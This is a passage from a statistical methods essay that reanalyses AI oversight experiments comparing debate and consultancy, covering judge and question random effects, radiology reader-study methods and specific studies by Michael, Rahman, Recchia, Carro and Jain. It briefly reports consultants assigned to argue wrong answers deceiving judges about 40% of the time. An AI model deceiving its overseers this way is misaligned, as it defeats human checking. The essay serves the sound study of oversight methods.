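In an oversight experiment, $\hat\theta_{ij}$ would be the accuracy of judge $j$ under protocol $i$. The term $\tau_i$ is the fixed effect of the protocol, $R_j$ is the judge's general skill, and $(\tau R)_{ij}$ is the part of her accuracy specific to that protocol. The model accounts for questions through correlations among the errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which arise because the judges decide the same questions, rather than through a separate term. It has three covariances: $\text{Cov}_1$ for the same judge under different protocols, $\text{Cov}_2$ for different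 judges under the same protocol, and $\text{Cov}_3$ for different judges under different protocols.

If a question set happens to suit debate, all the judges do better in debate but not in consultancy, which makes $\text{Cov}_2$ larger than $\text{Cov}_3$. For two protocols, the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{s_d^2}{J} + 2\max(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3,\ 0)$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $J$ judges' differences in accuracy. The first term is the squared standard error from the paired t-test, and the second adds the variation between questions that the t-test leaves out. Researchers estimate the covariances by leaving out or resampling cases, so a small panel of readers is less of a problem for this term.

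Few readers still make the first term uncertain, and the degrees of freedom allow for that. Hillis, in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods for receiver operating characteristic*, data, compared the 1992 and 1995 methods on a study with five readers and 114 patients. They give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance method and degrees of freedom. In 2007, Hillis, in *A Comparison of Denominator Degrees of Freedom Methods for Multiple Observer ROC* Analysis, examined the choice of degrees of freedom. His formula for two imaging methods is

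$$\nu = (J-1)\left(\frac{\text{squared standard error}}{s_d^2/J}\right)^2$$

In the running example, if we ignore the two panels' different halves, the first term is 0.0016 and the total is 0.0021. This gives 15 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.2 to 19.8 points, the same as the Satterthwaite calculation gives for the mixed model.

The method doesn't need to separate the judges' slopes from the noise, because both are part of $s_d$, so the judges' contribution can't disappear as it does in a singular fit. In the earlier example of a singular fit with five judges, the mixed model gave an interval of 1.9 to 18.1 points, and the radiology method gives 0.5 to 19.5. The radiology interval is wider mainly because the method has only eight degrees of freedom.

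The variance formula and the treatment of small panels also apply to oversight experiments, but the usual design doesn't. *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) readers-nested-in-test study designs* (Hillis and Sol, 2023) describes that design, in which each reader interprets each case with every imaging method. A radiologist can return to a scan weeks later, when she is unlikely to remember it, but a judge is more likely to remember a debate.

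Oversight researchers lose little precision by not showing the same judge a question twice. With 800 judgments, ten judges could each decide 80 questions under one protocol per question, or 40 questions under both. Using 40 questions would double the variance from question slopes from 0.0005 to 0.0010. Repetition would cancel any tendency of a question to mislead one particular judge, but even if such tendencies explained all the noise, the total variance would fall only from 0.0021 to 0.0020. Repeating questions would help more if the researchers had only 40 available.

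Hillis and Sol adapted the analysis for separate groups of readers. In their example, 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists interpreted the same test set. The R package MRMCaov, described in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Variance*, supports nested and partially paired designs as well as complete ones.

Some recent reader studies resemble oversight experiments because they compare experts working with and without AI assistance. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used the pseudovalue method for this comparison. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* used the combined radiology method for AUC, sensitivity and specificity. But it used a Mann-Whitney U test for the percentage of correct readings, the outcome that oversight researchers care about most. That test is meant for two independent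 groups and doesn't account for variation between cases.

### Tracking raters across items

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether an analysis tracks who gave each rating. They wanted to know how many items and raters a study needs to show that one AI model matches human ratings better than another. One of their datasets contains 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people.

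They simulated two models by resampling human ratings and randomly changing 30% of the ratings for the worse model. In one version they drew items and raters separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, so a strict rater was strict on every item. In the other they drew new raters for each item, so a rater's strictness did not carry over between items. They then calculated p-values for the difference between the models.

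With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when they tracked raters and 0.019 when they didn't. When they changed only 20% of the ratings, they needed 25,000 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy without tracking raters, and even 50,000 weren't enough with tracking. In a second dataset, where the same people rated batches of 20 social media comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

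The best number of raters per item also increased on some measures. For the average error in the distribution of ratings, it rose from 40 to 100 in the safety dataset and from 9 to 20 in the comments dataset. For accuracy, it stayed at 40 in the safety dataset and 1 in the comments dataset. Pandita and colleagues have good evidence that ignoring raters makes p-values too small, but their advice to recruit more raters per item depends on the measure.

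These numbers don't transfer directly to oversight experiments. Accuracy in this study is the agreement between two majority votes, not the share of individual judgments that are correct. The simulation also drew new raters for each model, so differences in strictness between raters didn't cancel as they do when every judge works under both protocols. Some of the simulated studies were much larger than the real datasets and reused the same ratings many times, which Pandita and colleagues acknowledge is a poor substitute for collecting more.

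## A debate study that modelled its judges but not its questions

In 2023, Michael and colleagues measured a 10-point advantage for debate, using 250 judgments by at most 19 people. They checked this result with a mixed model that had random effects for judges but none for questions, stories or debaters. Their published estimates are detailed enough to work out roughly how much these choices matter.

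### Who judged what, and when

The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. All were recruited both to debate and to judge. Random effects for judges therefore describe variation among practised debaters and researchers, not among people in general.

The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Most readers given 45 seconds with the text got these questions wrong, while everyone given unlimited time got them right. Usually two or three participants read a story and argued about it, and the others each judged one question on it. This saved reading time, but sessions on the same story therefore shared a small group of debaters.

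The study tested debate and consultancy, each with either human experts or GPT-4, which made four settings. The researchers collected 413 sessions: 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. Human debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, so the settings covered different periods. The participants also changed before collection ended in August.

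Some judges therefore had months of practice with debates before their first consultancy. When the team began holding regular feedback sessions, participants already had a lot of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. This difference in experience could have exaggerated debate's advantage. The schedule could also have shrunk that advantage, since the consultancies all came late, when judges knew the task better. A random effect for judges can't correct for either bias, because each judge's intercept stays the same from February to August.

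### A p-value that depends on one debate

The researchers used a proportion test to compare the 84% accuracy in human debate with the 74% in human consultancy, and got p = 0.04. The test assumes that every judgment is independent, which they say in a footnote is not strictly true. They had drawn several questions from each story, held several debates on some questions and had a different mix of participants in each setting.

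The percentages and the p-value match 130 correct judgments out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy. The resulting 24 debate errors and 25 consultancy errors also fit the paper's error analysis, where the percentages are all multiples of 1/24 for debates and 1/25 for consultancies. The test gives p = 0.043 with these counts, but one more wrong judgment in debate would have raised it to 0.059. The continuity correction that R's `prop.test` applies by default would have raised it to 0.063. The appendix lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and 130 correct out of 155 gives p = 0.056.

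The binomial 95% interval for the protocol effect runs from about 0 to 21 points. It describes the evidence better than the p-value because changing one judgment barely changes the interval.

The finding that debates are shorter than consultancies is much more robust. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0, a difference of about five standard errors. If dependence between sessions doubled the standard error, the difference would still be 2.5 standard errors from zero. The difference in accuracy is only two standard errors from zero to begin with, so even a small increase in the standard error matters.

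### The mixed model and its estimates

To check whether changes in who was judging could explain the result, Michael and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the four settings:

$$\log\frac{p_{sj}}{1-p_{sj}}=\beta_0+\beta_{1s}+u_{0j}+u_{1sj}$$

$$u_{0j}\sim N(0,\sigma_0^2),\qquad u_{1sj}\sim N(0,\sigma_{1s}^2)$$

Here $p_{sj}$ is the chance that judge $j$ is right in setting $s$. Human debate is the reference setting, so $\beta_0$ is the log-odds for an average judge in human debate, and $\beta_{1s}$ is the difference in log-odds between setting $s$ and human debate. The intercept $u_{0j}$ is judge $j$'s general skill. The slope $u_{1sj}$ is how much that skill rises or falls in setting $s$, and it is fixed at zero for human debate. The model draws a judge's intercept and her three slopes independently.

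The estimates of the intercept and its variance are $\beta_0 = 1.8$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.2$. The table gives the coefficients, p-values and slope variances. Its two columns of modelled accuracies use the conversions from log-odds described earlier.

| Setting | Coefficient | p | Slope variance | Average judge | Averaged over judges | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | – | 0 | 86% | 85% | 84% |
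| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.0487 | 0.3 | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.2646 | 0.6 | 79% | 76% | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 0.9435 | 2.8 | 86% | 78% | 80% |

For an average judge, human debate is about 11 points better than human consultancy. The model includes a slope for each judge, so the p-value of 0.0487 accounts for differences in how much debate helps each one.

Judges' measured accuracy was four points lower with a GPT-4 consultant than with two human debaters, although the coefficient in the AI consultancy row is zero. The two results are compatible because the model estimates that judges differ greatly in this setting. With a total variance of 3.0, about two thirds of judges would have accuracies between 52% and 97%. This estimate is very uncertain because the 76 sessions amount to only four per participant.

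### The interval behind p = 0.0487

The paper gives no interval for the coefficient of −0.7, but one can be calculated from the p-value if it comes from a Wald test, the usual kind for such models. The estimate is then 1.97 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is $0.7/1.97$, or about 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from −1.40 to just below zero. Because the coefficient is rounded from a value between −0.65 and −0.75, the lower end could be anywhere from −1.3 to −1.5. If accuracy in human debate is held at 86%, an average judge's accuracy in consultancy could be anywhere from 60% to almost 86%.

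A rough way to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances is to use a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of judges:

| Reference distribution | p | 95% interval for the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.049 | −1.40 to 0.00 |
| t, 18 degrees of freedom | 0.064 | −1.45 to 0.05 |
| t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.077 | −1.49 to 0.09 |

The last row matters because only judges who worked in both human settings provide direct evidence of how the protocol effect varies, and those who left before June did not work in both. In a logistic model, the t distribution is only a guide. Using it moves the result across the 5% threshold but hardly changes the range of plausible effects.

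The slope variance of 0.3 is a greater source of uncertainty. Participants averaged about eight human debates and five human consultancies each. With so few sessions, noise alone gives one judge's measured effect a variance of about 2 in squared log-odds, several times the slope variance. With 19 judges, a true slope variance of 1 would be hard to tell from 0.3. In a balanced approximation, a variance of 1 would raise the coefficient's standard error to about 0.40 and give an interval from −1.5 to 0.1.

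### Why the reference setting matters

In an ordinary regression, the choice of reference setting affects only how the results are presented. In this model it also restricts what the model can find. The variance of judges' log-odds in setting $s$ is

$$\sigma_0^2+\sigma_{1s}^2\ \ge\ \sigma_0^2$$

and for human debate it is $\sigma_0^2$ alone. Judges therefore have to vary at least as much in the three other settings as they do in human debate, whatever the data look like. The estimated variances are 0.2 for human debate, 0.5 for human consultancy, 0.8 for AI debate and 3.0 for AI consultancy. The authors remark on the large variation in AI consultancy. Its size comes from the data, but no setting could have come out below human debate.

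Suppose the true variances were the other way round, 0.5 in human debate and 0.2 in human consultancy. If the model included only these two settings, its best fit would give both the same variance, somewhere in between, and set the slope variance to zero. The interval on the protocol effect would be too narrow. With consultancy as the reference, the same model could fit the same data with a slope variance of 0.3 and a wider interval.

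The restriction may have done little harm here, since the estimated slope variance for human consultancy is above zero. But a reader can't tell from the published estimates how much the p-value of 0.0487 would change with another reference, and an increase of 0.002 would make it nonsignificant.

Estimating all the correlations would remove the dependence on the reference setting. It would take ten variances and covariances for the four settings instead of four variances, and with 19 judges the fit would probably be singular. A simpler alternative is

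```r
correct ~ setting + (1 | judge) + (1 | judge:setting)
```

which gives each judge a general skill and a separate deviation in each of the four settings. It has only two variances and treats all settings alike, at the price of assuming that judges vary equally in each. To compare just the two human settings, researchers can also drop the AI sessions and code the protocol as ½ and −½.

### What 1.5 sessions per question can reveal

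Michael and colleagues justify leaving out questions and stories with a comparison of variances. If some questions were much harder than others, two judgments on the same question would tend to agree, and the variance within questions would be clearly lower than the variance overall. They calculated the variance for each question or story with more than one session and averaged the results:

| Setting | Overall variance | Sessions per story | Variance within stories | Sessions per question | Variance within questions |
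|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.13 | 2.87 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Human consultancy | 0.20 | 1.88 | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| AI debate | 0.17 | 1.89 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| AI consultancy | 0.16 | 1.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 | – |

Only one of the seven averages is lower than the overall variance, and by just 0.01. The authors report no clear evidence that the choice of story or question strongly determines the outcome. That is a fair description of the table, but the table doesn't show that the questions were about equally hard.

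The logic of the comparison is sound, because the overall variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{average of }p_q(1-p_q)+\text{variance of }p_q$$

where $p_q$ is the accuracy on question $q$ and $\bar p$ is the average over questions. If accuracy on different questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the second part would be 0.04. The variance within questions in human debate should then be about 0.09 instead of 0.13.

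This estimate is imprecise because few questions had a second debate. The 155 human debates, at 1.45 per question, covered about 107 questions, so at most 48 questions had more than one debate. For a question with two debates, the variance is 0 if both judges are right or both are wrong, and 0.5 otherwise. An average of 0.15 therefore means that about 14 of 48 pairs disagreed. The standard error of that average is about 0.033, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.085 to 0.215. The lower end would leave a variance of 0.045 for differences between questions, or a standard deviation of 21 points. The table is thus compatible with equally hard questions and with a spread as large as the 20 points assumed in earlier examples.

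The figures in the table are noisy. In AI debate, the variance within questions is 0.21, which is higher than the overall variance of 0.17. With enough data that couldn't happen, provided the questions judged twice are typical of the rest. The 0.21 comes from at most 12 questions, and five disagreements among 12 pairs would produce it. To measure the variance within questions in human debate to within 0.02 either way, the researchers would have needed about 500 questions with two debates each.

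### How much the missing effects could matter

Having so few sessions per question makes the table uninformative, but it also limits the damage from leaving questions out. A question judged once contributes its difficulty to the ordinary scatter, which the binomial formula already includes. Only repeated sessions on the same question add variance that the formula misses. For one setting this is

$$\sigma_Q^2\,\frac{\sum_q n_q(n_q-1)}{n^2}$$

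where $n_q$ is the number of sessions on question $q$, $n$ is the total number of sessions in the setting and $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across questions. With 48 pairs among the human debates, 35 among the human consultancies and a $\sigma_Q$ of 20 points, the standard error of the protocol effect rises from 5.3 to 5.8 points. If the same variation lay entirely between stories and the sessions were spread evenly over them, it would rise to 6.1 points. Any questions or stories used in both settings would make the increase smaller, because their difficulty would partly cancel.

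The debaters could matter about as much. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so the measured accuracy in consultancy depends on how good those particular people were at deceiving. Suppose 12 consultants each defended a wrong answer four times, and judges' accuracy varied between consultants with a standard deviation of 20 points. That variation alone would raise the standard error from 5.3 to 5.9 points. In debate, an opponent can expose a skilled liar, but opponents differ in skill too.

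Adding the story and consultant terms gives a standard error of 6.6 points and an interval from about −2.5 to 23.4 points, before allowing for judge slopes. Most of this interval is above zero, so the experiment is moderate evidence that debate between skilled people beats consultancy on questions like these, though the gain could be anything from negligible to more than 20 points. The experiment is too small to support the paper's stronger statement that it demonstrates the benefit of debate. Michael and colleagues also report that earlier experiments with one or two turns of debate on the same dataset had found no significant improvement, though the judges in those experiments could skim the story.

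### A model for the released data

The data are public. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) is a 19-megabyte dataset that New York University's archive has held since September 2024. The appendix's calculations require the judge, question and story of each session, and if the files also identify the debaters and give dates, they could support a fuller model of the 250 human sessions. In the R package brms it would be

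```r
brm(correct ~ debate + practice +
      (1 + debate | judge) + (1 | story/question) +
      (1 | mm(honest, dishonest,
              weights = cbind(w_h, w_d), scale = FALSE)),
    family = bernoulli(), data = human)
```

The variable `practice` is the standardized number of sessions the judge had already completed. The `mm` term gives each debater one persuasiveness score. The weight `w_h` is 1 for the debater defending the correct answer, and `w_d` is −1 for the one defending the wrong answer. In consultancy, the missing expert gets a weight of zero and a placeholder name.

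This model has no slopes for questions, because few questions had several sessions under both protocols. It still estimates five standard deviations and a correlation from only 49 wrong judgments, so the priors would matter, and the analyst should report results under more than one set of priors. The effect of `practice` is also hard to separate from the effect of the protocol, since all the early sessions were debates. Repeating the analysis with only the debates from June onwards would show whether the result depends on the earlier ones.

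No reanalysis along these lines appears to have been published. The closest thing is an online comment by Valentine, a member of the team behind the study by Khan and colleagues. The team had GPT-4 judge the human transcripts from Michael and colleagues, and it too was more accurate with debates than with consultancies. But the questions, stories and debaters were the same, so if the consultancies happened to involve harder stories or unusually good liars, that could explain GPT-4's result as well.

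## How other oversight studies have treated judges and questions

Later experiments with human judges have mostly been larger than the one by Michael and colleagues. Khan and colleagues used 21 judges in 2024, and studies from 2025 and 2026 recruited from 68 to more than 500 people. With that many judges, judge slopes usually add little to the variance. The results depend more on who judged which questions, and on differences between the protocols' sessions that no random effect can remove.

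### A model with judges but no claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue about factual claims on COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with skeptical ones. The judges decided 121 claims in 448 consultancies and 448 debates, and were right in 60.0% of the consultancies and 70.1% of the debates. The paper reports p < 0.01 for this difference without naming a test. The binomial formula gives a similar result, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 16.3 points.

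The regression that includes both protocols is

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij})=\beta_0+\beta_1\text{Belief}_i+\beta_2\text{Interven}_i+\beta_3\text{Belief}_i\times\text{Interven}_i+\beta_4\text{LLMExp}_i+u_i$$

where $i$ is the judge, $j$ is the claim, "Interven" is the protocol and "LLMExp" is the judge's experience with language models. The only random effect is the judge's intercept $u_i$. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the claim, although each claim came up about 3.7 times under each protocol. The model also has no judge slopes, although every judge who saw debates had also seen consultancies.

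The running example has slope standard deviations of 10 points for judges and 20 for questions. With those values, the missing terms would add roughly $0.01/51$ and $0.04/121$ to the variance of the protocol effect, which would raise the standard error from 3.2 to 3.9 points and give an interval from 2.4 to 17.7. GPT-4o picked claims that matched each judge's survey questions, so some claims probably came up more often than others. If 60 claims had supplied nearly all the sessions, the lower end would fall to about 1.6 points, and debate would still have an advantage in both cases.

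The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. All 68 judges did their consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Suppose these 51 had been right in 65% of their consultancies and the other 17 in 45%. The overall figure would still be 60%, but debate's advantage among the 51 would be five points instead of ten. Comparing the protocols within the 51 would remove this bias, but no analysis can remove the effect of practice, because no judge saw debates first.

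Before reading any arguments, the judges were right about 63.2% of the claims in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancies, so the selected judges knew little more about COVID-19 than the full group. They may still have been better at questioning an adviser.

Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones. The text gives p = 0.2 for the smaller difference, while the caption of the main figure gives p < 0.01. The interaction term, which estimates how much more debate helps one group than the other, has an odds ratio of 1.55 with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, so the data are compatible with debate helping both groups equally. The interval would probably be wider if the model included claims and judge slopes.

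### How the consultant's side can pass for a judge's skill

A judge's score in consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant happened to defend the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of the 230 with an incorrect one.

Suppose two equally good judges each take part in seven consultancies. If the consultant argues for the correct answer in five of the first judge's sessions and two of the second's, the judges can expect to score 71% and 50%. On a plot of accuracy by judge, the first would look skilled and the second unskilled. If a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues in every session, about 45% of judges will get a split at least this uneven.

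In consultancy, a judge's score can depend on which sides the consultants were assigned to argue. Debates don't have this problem because both sides always appear. Khan and colleagues found more variation between judges in consultancy than in debate, and some of it may have come from the assigned sides. Chance alone makes the spread of scores about 27% wider at their consultancy accuracy of 78% than at their debate accuracy of 88%, and a judge's luck with sides is part of that chance.

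Whether a regression model counts this luck as skill depends on how the researchers assigned the sides. If they tossed a coin for every session, the binomial formula already includes the extra scatter. The estimated variance between judges is then about right, though the estimate for an individual judge still partly reflects her luck.

If the share of sessions with an incorrect consultant varies between judges by more than chance would produce, the model will show differences in skill that don't exist. Suppose half the judges have an incorrect consultant in 70% of their sessions and the other half in 30%. With the accuracies above, the two groups would average 51% and 70% even if all the judges were equally skilled. The estimated standard deviation between judges would be about nine points, and more sessions per judge would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

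Giving every judge exactly half of each kind creates the opposite error. The gap between the two kinds of session adds to the scatter within each judge's results, so the model expects it to add to the scatter between judges as well, which it doesn't. In a linear model without the consultant's side, the estimated variance between judges is then too low by

$$\frac{g^2}{4(n-1)}$$

where $g$ is the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect consultants and $n$ is the number of consultancies per judge. With a gap of 47 points and eight consultancies each, judges whose skill varies with a standard deviation of nine points would appear identical.

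When judges all rely on the same AI answers, their scores can also vary less than they would by chance. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), each participant judged 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. In the control group, accuracy averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of only four points between people. Independent judgments, each with a 74% chance of being correct, would have given a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Ten other people who worked without AI answers averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points. The variance between judges therefore depends on the protocol as well as on the people.

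Researchers can keep the assigned side out of the judge effects by adding it to the model:

```r
glmer(correct ~ debate + side + (1 + debate + side || judge) +
        (1 + debate || question), family = binomial, data = d)
```

The variable `side` is ½ when the consultant is correct, −½ when the consultant is incorrect and 0 in debate. Each judge's slope on `side` measures how readily she follows a consultant. To get the protocol effect in percentage points, researchers should predict accuracy for each side and then average the two predictions, since averaging the log-odds first gives a different result.

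In the COVID-19 data, the consultant's side also helps explain the difference between mainstream and skeptical judges. Mainstream judges agreed with the consultant in 78% of their consultancies and skeptical judges in 67%. The two groups were about equally accurate with a correct consultant (86% and 82%), but with an incorrect one mainstream judges were right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for skeptical judges. Mainstream judges also had slightly more incorrect consultants than correct ones. Weighting correct and incorrect consultants equally reduces debate's advantage from 15.2 to 13.8 points for mainstream judges and from 10.0 to 9.4 points for all judges.

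### Two p-values from the same ratings

The 48-question experiment also shows how much a missing judge slope can matter. Recchia and colleagues assigned 106 people either to the control group or to a group that also received research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants gave a probability for each possible answer before seeing GPT-4's answer and again after their research. The researchers preregistered two analyses.

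The main analysis was a t-test on one accuracy score per person. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with guidance and 74% without it (p = 0.19). A second t-test compared how much people improved, measured as the change in the log-odds they assigned to the correct answer. The average improvement was 1.00 with guidance and 1.17 without it (p = 0.09).

The other analysis was a mixed model on the individual ratings:

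$$\text{logit}(p)=\beta_0+\beta_1\text{group}+\beta_2\text{time}+\beta_3(\text{group}\times\text{time})+\text{covariates}+u_{\text{participant}}+w_{\text{topic}}+v_{\text{item(topic)}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a participant assigned to the correct answer, and the covariates are medical, legal and language experience, and native-level English. The coefficient $\beta_3$ compares the improvement in the two groups, as the t-test does. The estimate was almost the same, −0.16, but the p-value was 0.010.

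The two analyses disagree because the mixed model has no random slope to let people differ in how much they improve. Its standard error is 0.060, with an interval from −0.28 to −0.04, while the t-test's is about 0.10, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.02. The gap between the two standard errors implies that individual improvements had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. The mixed model excluded nine people who had not answered the background questions, but a version with all 106 participants and no covariates gave the same pattern.

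The t-test leaves out something too, because it treats the 48 questions as fixed. The guidance probably helped more on some questions than on others, since experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert. If the effect of guidance varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the t-test's standard error would rise by about a tenth. A model for both sources of variation is simplest with one row for each person and question, containing the change in log-odds:

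```r
lmer(change ~ guided + (1 | participant) + (1 + guided || item), data = d)
```

With `guided` coded as ½ and −½, the participant intercept now measures how much more or less a person improves than others in the same group. Subtracting the first rating from the second also removes anything that makes a question easy for one person in particular. Both ratings share this effect, and the published model has no term for it.

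The study had only four topics, and the published fit was singular because the estimated variance between them was zero. Questions varied far more than participants (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29), as one would expect when everyone reads the same AI answers.

Recchia and colleagues made the t-tests their primary analysis and concluded that guidance gave no overall benefit. A reader who saw only the mixed model would have concluded that guidance does harm. That conclusion would also depend on the first of two waves of participants, in which people with guidance did significantly worse on every measure. Before the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers, and they found no such difference in that wave.

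### When the planned model doesn't fit

In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each from a pool of 192. Each person talked to GPT-3.5 about the questions, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The preregistered models had random intercepts for participants and questions, but some of them, including both logistic models of accuracy, had singular fits or failed to converge.

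The data were very sparse because each question went to about four people, so only 2% of the possible participant-question pairs occurred. Every participant also answered twice, before and after the conversation, but the models had no random intercept for each participant-question pair. The researchers reported the failed and singular fits alongside simpler models with no random effects. The two versions led to the same conclusion wherever both produced a result.

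That agreement is unsurprising because the two groups contained different people and each person answered only four questions, so repeated judgments could do little to distort the comparison between groups. The final accuracy was 73% for people who read the arguments and 69% for those who didn't. Based on the published intervals, the difference has a 95% interval of about −2 to 10 points, and moderate variation between questions would not change that interval much. The small number of judgments is a bigger limitation here than using the wrong statistical model.

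The design also avoids the problem with the consultant's side, because GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped on the remaining question (p < 0.001). Each person answered only one such question, so dependence between judgments by the same person cannot explain the result. Several people shared each question, but the difference is probably too large for that to matter much. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

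### One session for each judge

Another way to avoid repeated judgments is to use each person only once, as Carro and colleagues did with their 507 participants. Differences between judges then become part of the residual variation, so the results of a simple test already generalize to new judges. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). These percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people.

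The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their answer and compares how many went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. It therefore tests the change within the debate group, not the difference between debate and consultancy. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which matches 41 and 39 of 80 people.

The final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a binomial interval from about −6 to 24 points. The improvements differ by almost 19 points, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more wrong answers to correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people improved during the debates but weak evidence that debate beats consultancy.

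The questions are not independent even though each judge was used only once, because the 100 subtopics belong to ten topics. About nine people in the debate condition shared each topic, and McNemar's test does not account for this. If the improvement varied across topics with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of topics alone would contribute $15/\sqrt{10}$, or 4.7 points, to the standard error of the average improvement.

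Carro and colleagues accounted for topics when they asked people about a different subtopic from the one in the debate. Final accuracy was 58.4%, and a bootstrap that resampled whole topics gave an interval from 49% to 67%. The percentages fit a sample of 89 people, for which the binomial interval is 48% to 69%. An interval that accounts for topics should usually be at least as wide as the binomial one, but a bootstrap with only ten topics tends to give an interval that is too narrow.

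In other sessions, small groups discussed the question after the debate. The researchers treated each discussion room as a cluster, since people who have talked to each other no longer answer independently. Accuracy in these groups rose from 52.0% to 63.0% during the debate, before any discussion (corrected p = 0.118).

They also calculated how accurate groups would have been if they had voted. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple vote and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence (p = 0.028 for both). These votes reuse the answers of people from the main debate condition and the discussion groups, so they are not separate evidence that debate works, even though each has its own p-value.

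### Majority votes and a random factor with three levels

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can improve on an AI system that is more accurate than they are. The task was checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and unassisted people 75.1%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, so the researchers used a majority vote of human raters for those and kept the AI's labels for the other 1,638.

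The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. The difference had p = 0.001 in a logistic mixed model with random intercepts for the sentence and for the source of the label (the AI, an unassisted human or an assisted human).

Three levels are very few for estimating a variance, and the source is also an odd choice for a random effect. The two combinations share all their AI labels and differ only in whether assisted or unassisted people labeled the other 280 sentences. The researchers wanted to measure that difference, and a model that treats it as random variation can attribute the protocol effect to the sources. The small p-value suggests that the estimated variance between sources was close to zero, in which case the term had almost no effect on the results.

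The result doesn't depend on this model. On the 280 sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time without assistance and 84.5% with it, a gain of about 37 sentences. If errors in the two sets of votes were independent, that gain would be 3.7 standard errors, so differences between sentences are unlikely to explain it.

Differences between the raters might explain the result. A majority vote leaves one label per sentence, so the analysis resembles Clark's by-item test and cannot show how the result varies between raters. The assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. Practice seems to help a great deal in this task, since unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same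 sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to overstate the combination's accuracy.

An earlier round had compared nine kinds of assistance with an unassisted baseline at the same time, with different raters in each condition. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy was 73.3% with search results and quotations and 69.3% without assistance (p = 0.023 in a logistic mixed model). The other kinds of assistance, including a version of debate that showed the AI's arguments for both ratings, were not significantly better than the baseline.

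About 72 people took part in each condition, which implies roughly 1,200 ratings of the difficult sentences per condition. A binomial test that treats all those ratings as independent gives p = 0.03, so the mixed model made the result no less certain than that test would. If raters' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of eight points, the p-value would be about 0.08 and the interval about −0.4 to 8.4 points. Random intercepts for raters would be enough to account for this variation, because different people worked in each condition.

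Jain and colleagues also ran nine comparisons with the baseline. If no kind of assistance worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or less. In the last round, search results and quotations made no significant difference (p = 0.647). The researchers conclude that practised raters no longer needed the help. Another explanation is that the earlier gain was partly luck.

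### Language models as judges

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak language models and compared debate, consultancy and direct answers across many tasks. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton's team found that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy when the AI could choose which answer to defend. Researchers can run thousands of sessions with model judges and get precise results for each judge model, but confidence intervals based only on the variation between questions don't apply to new ones.

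The experiments by Carro and colleagues show how much that can matter. Besides the human participants, they tested five commercial models as judges, without giving them any prior beliefs. Accuracy changed as follows:

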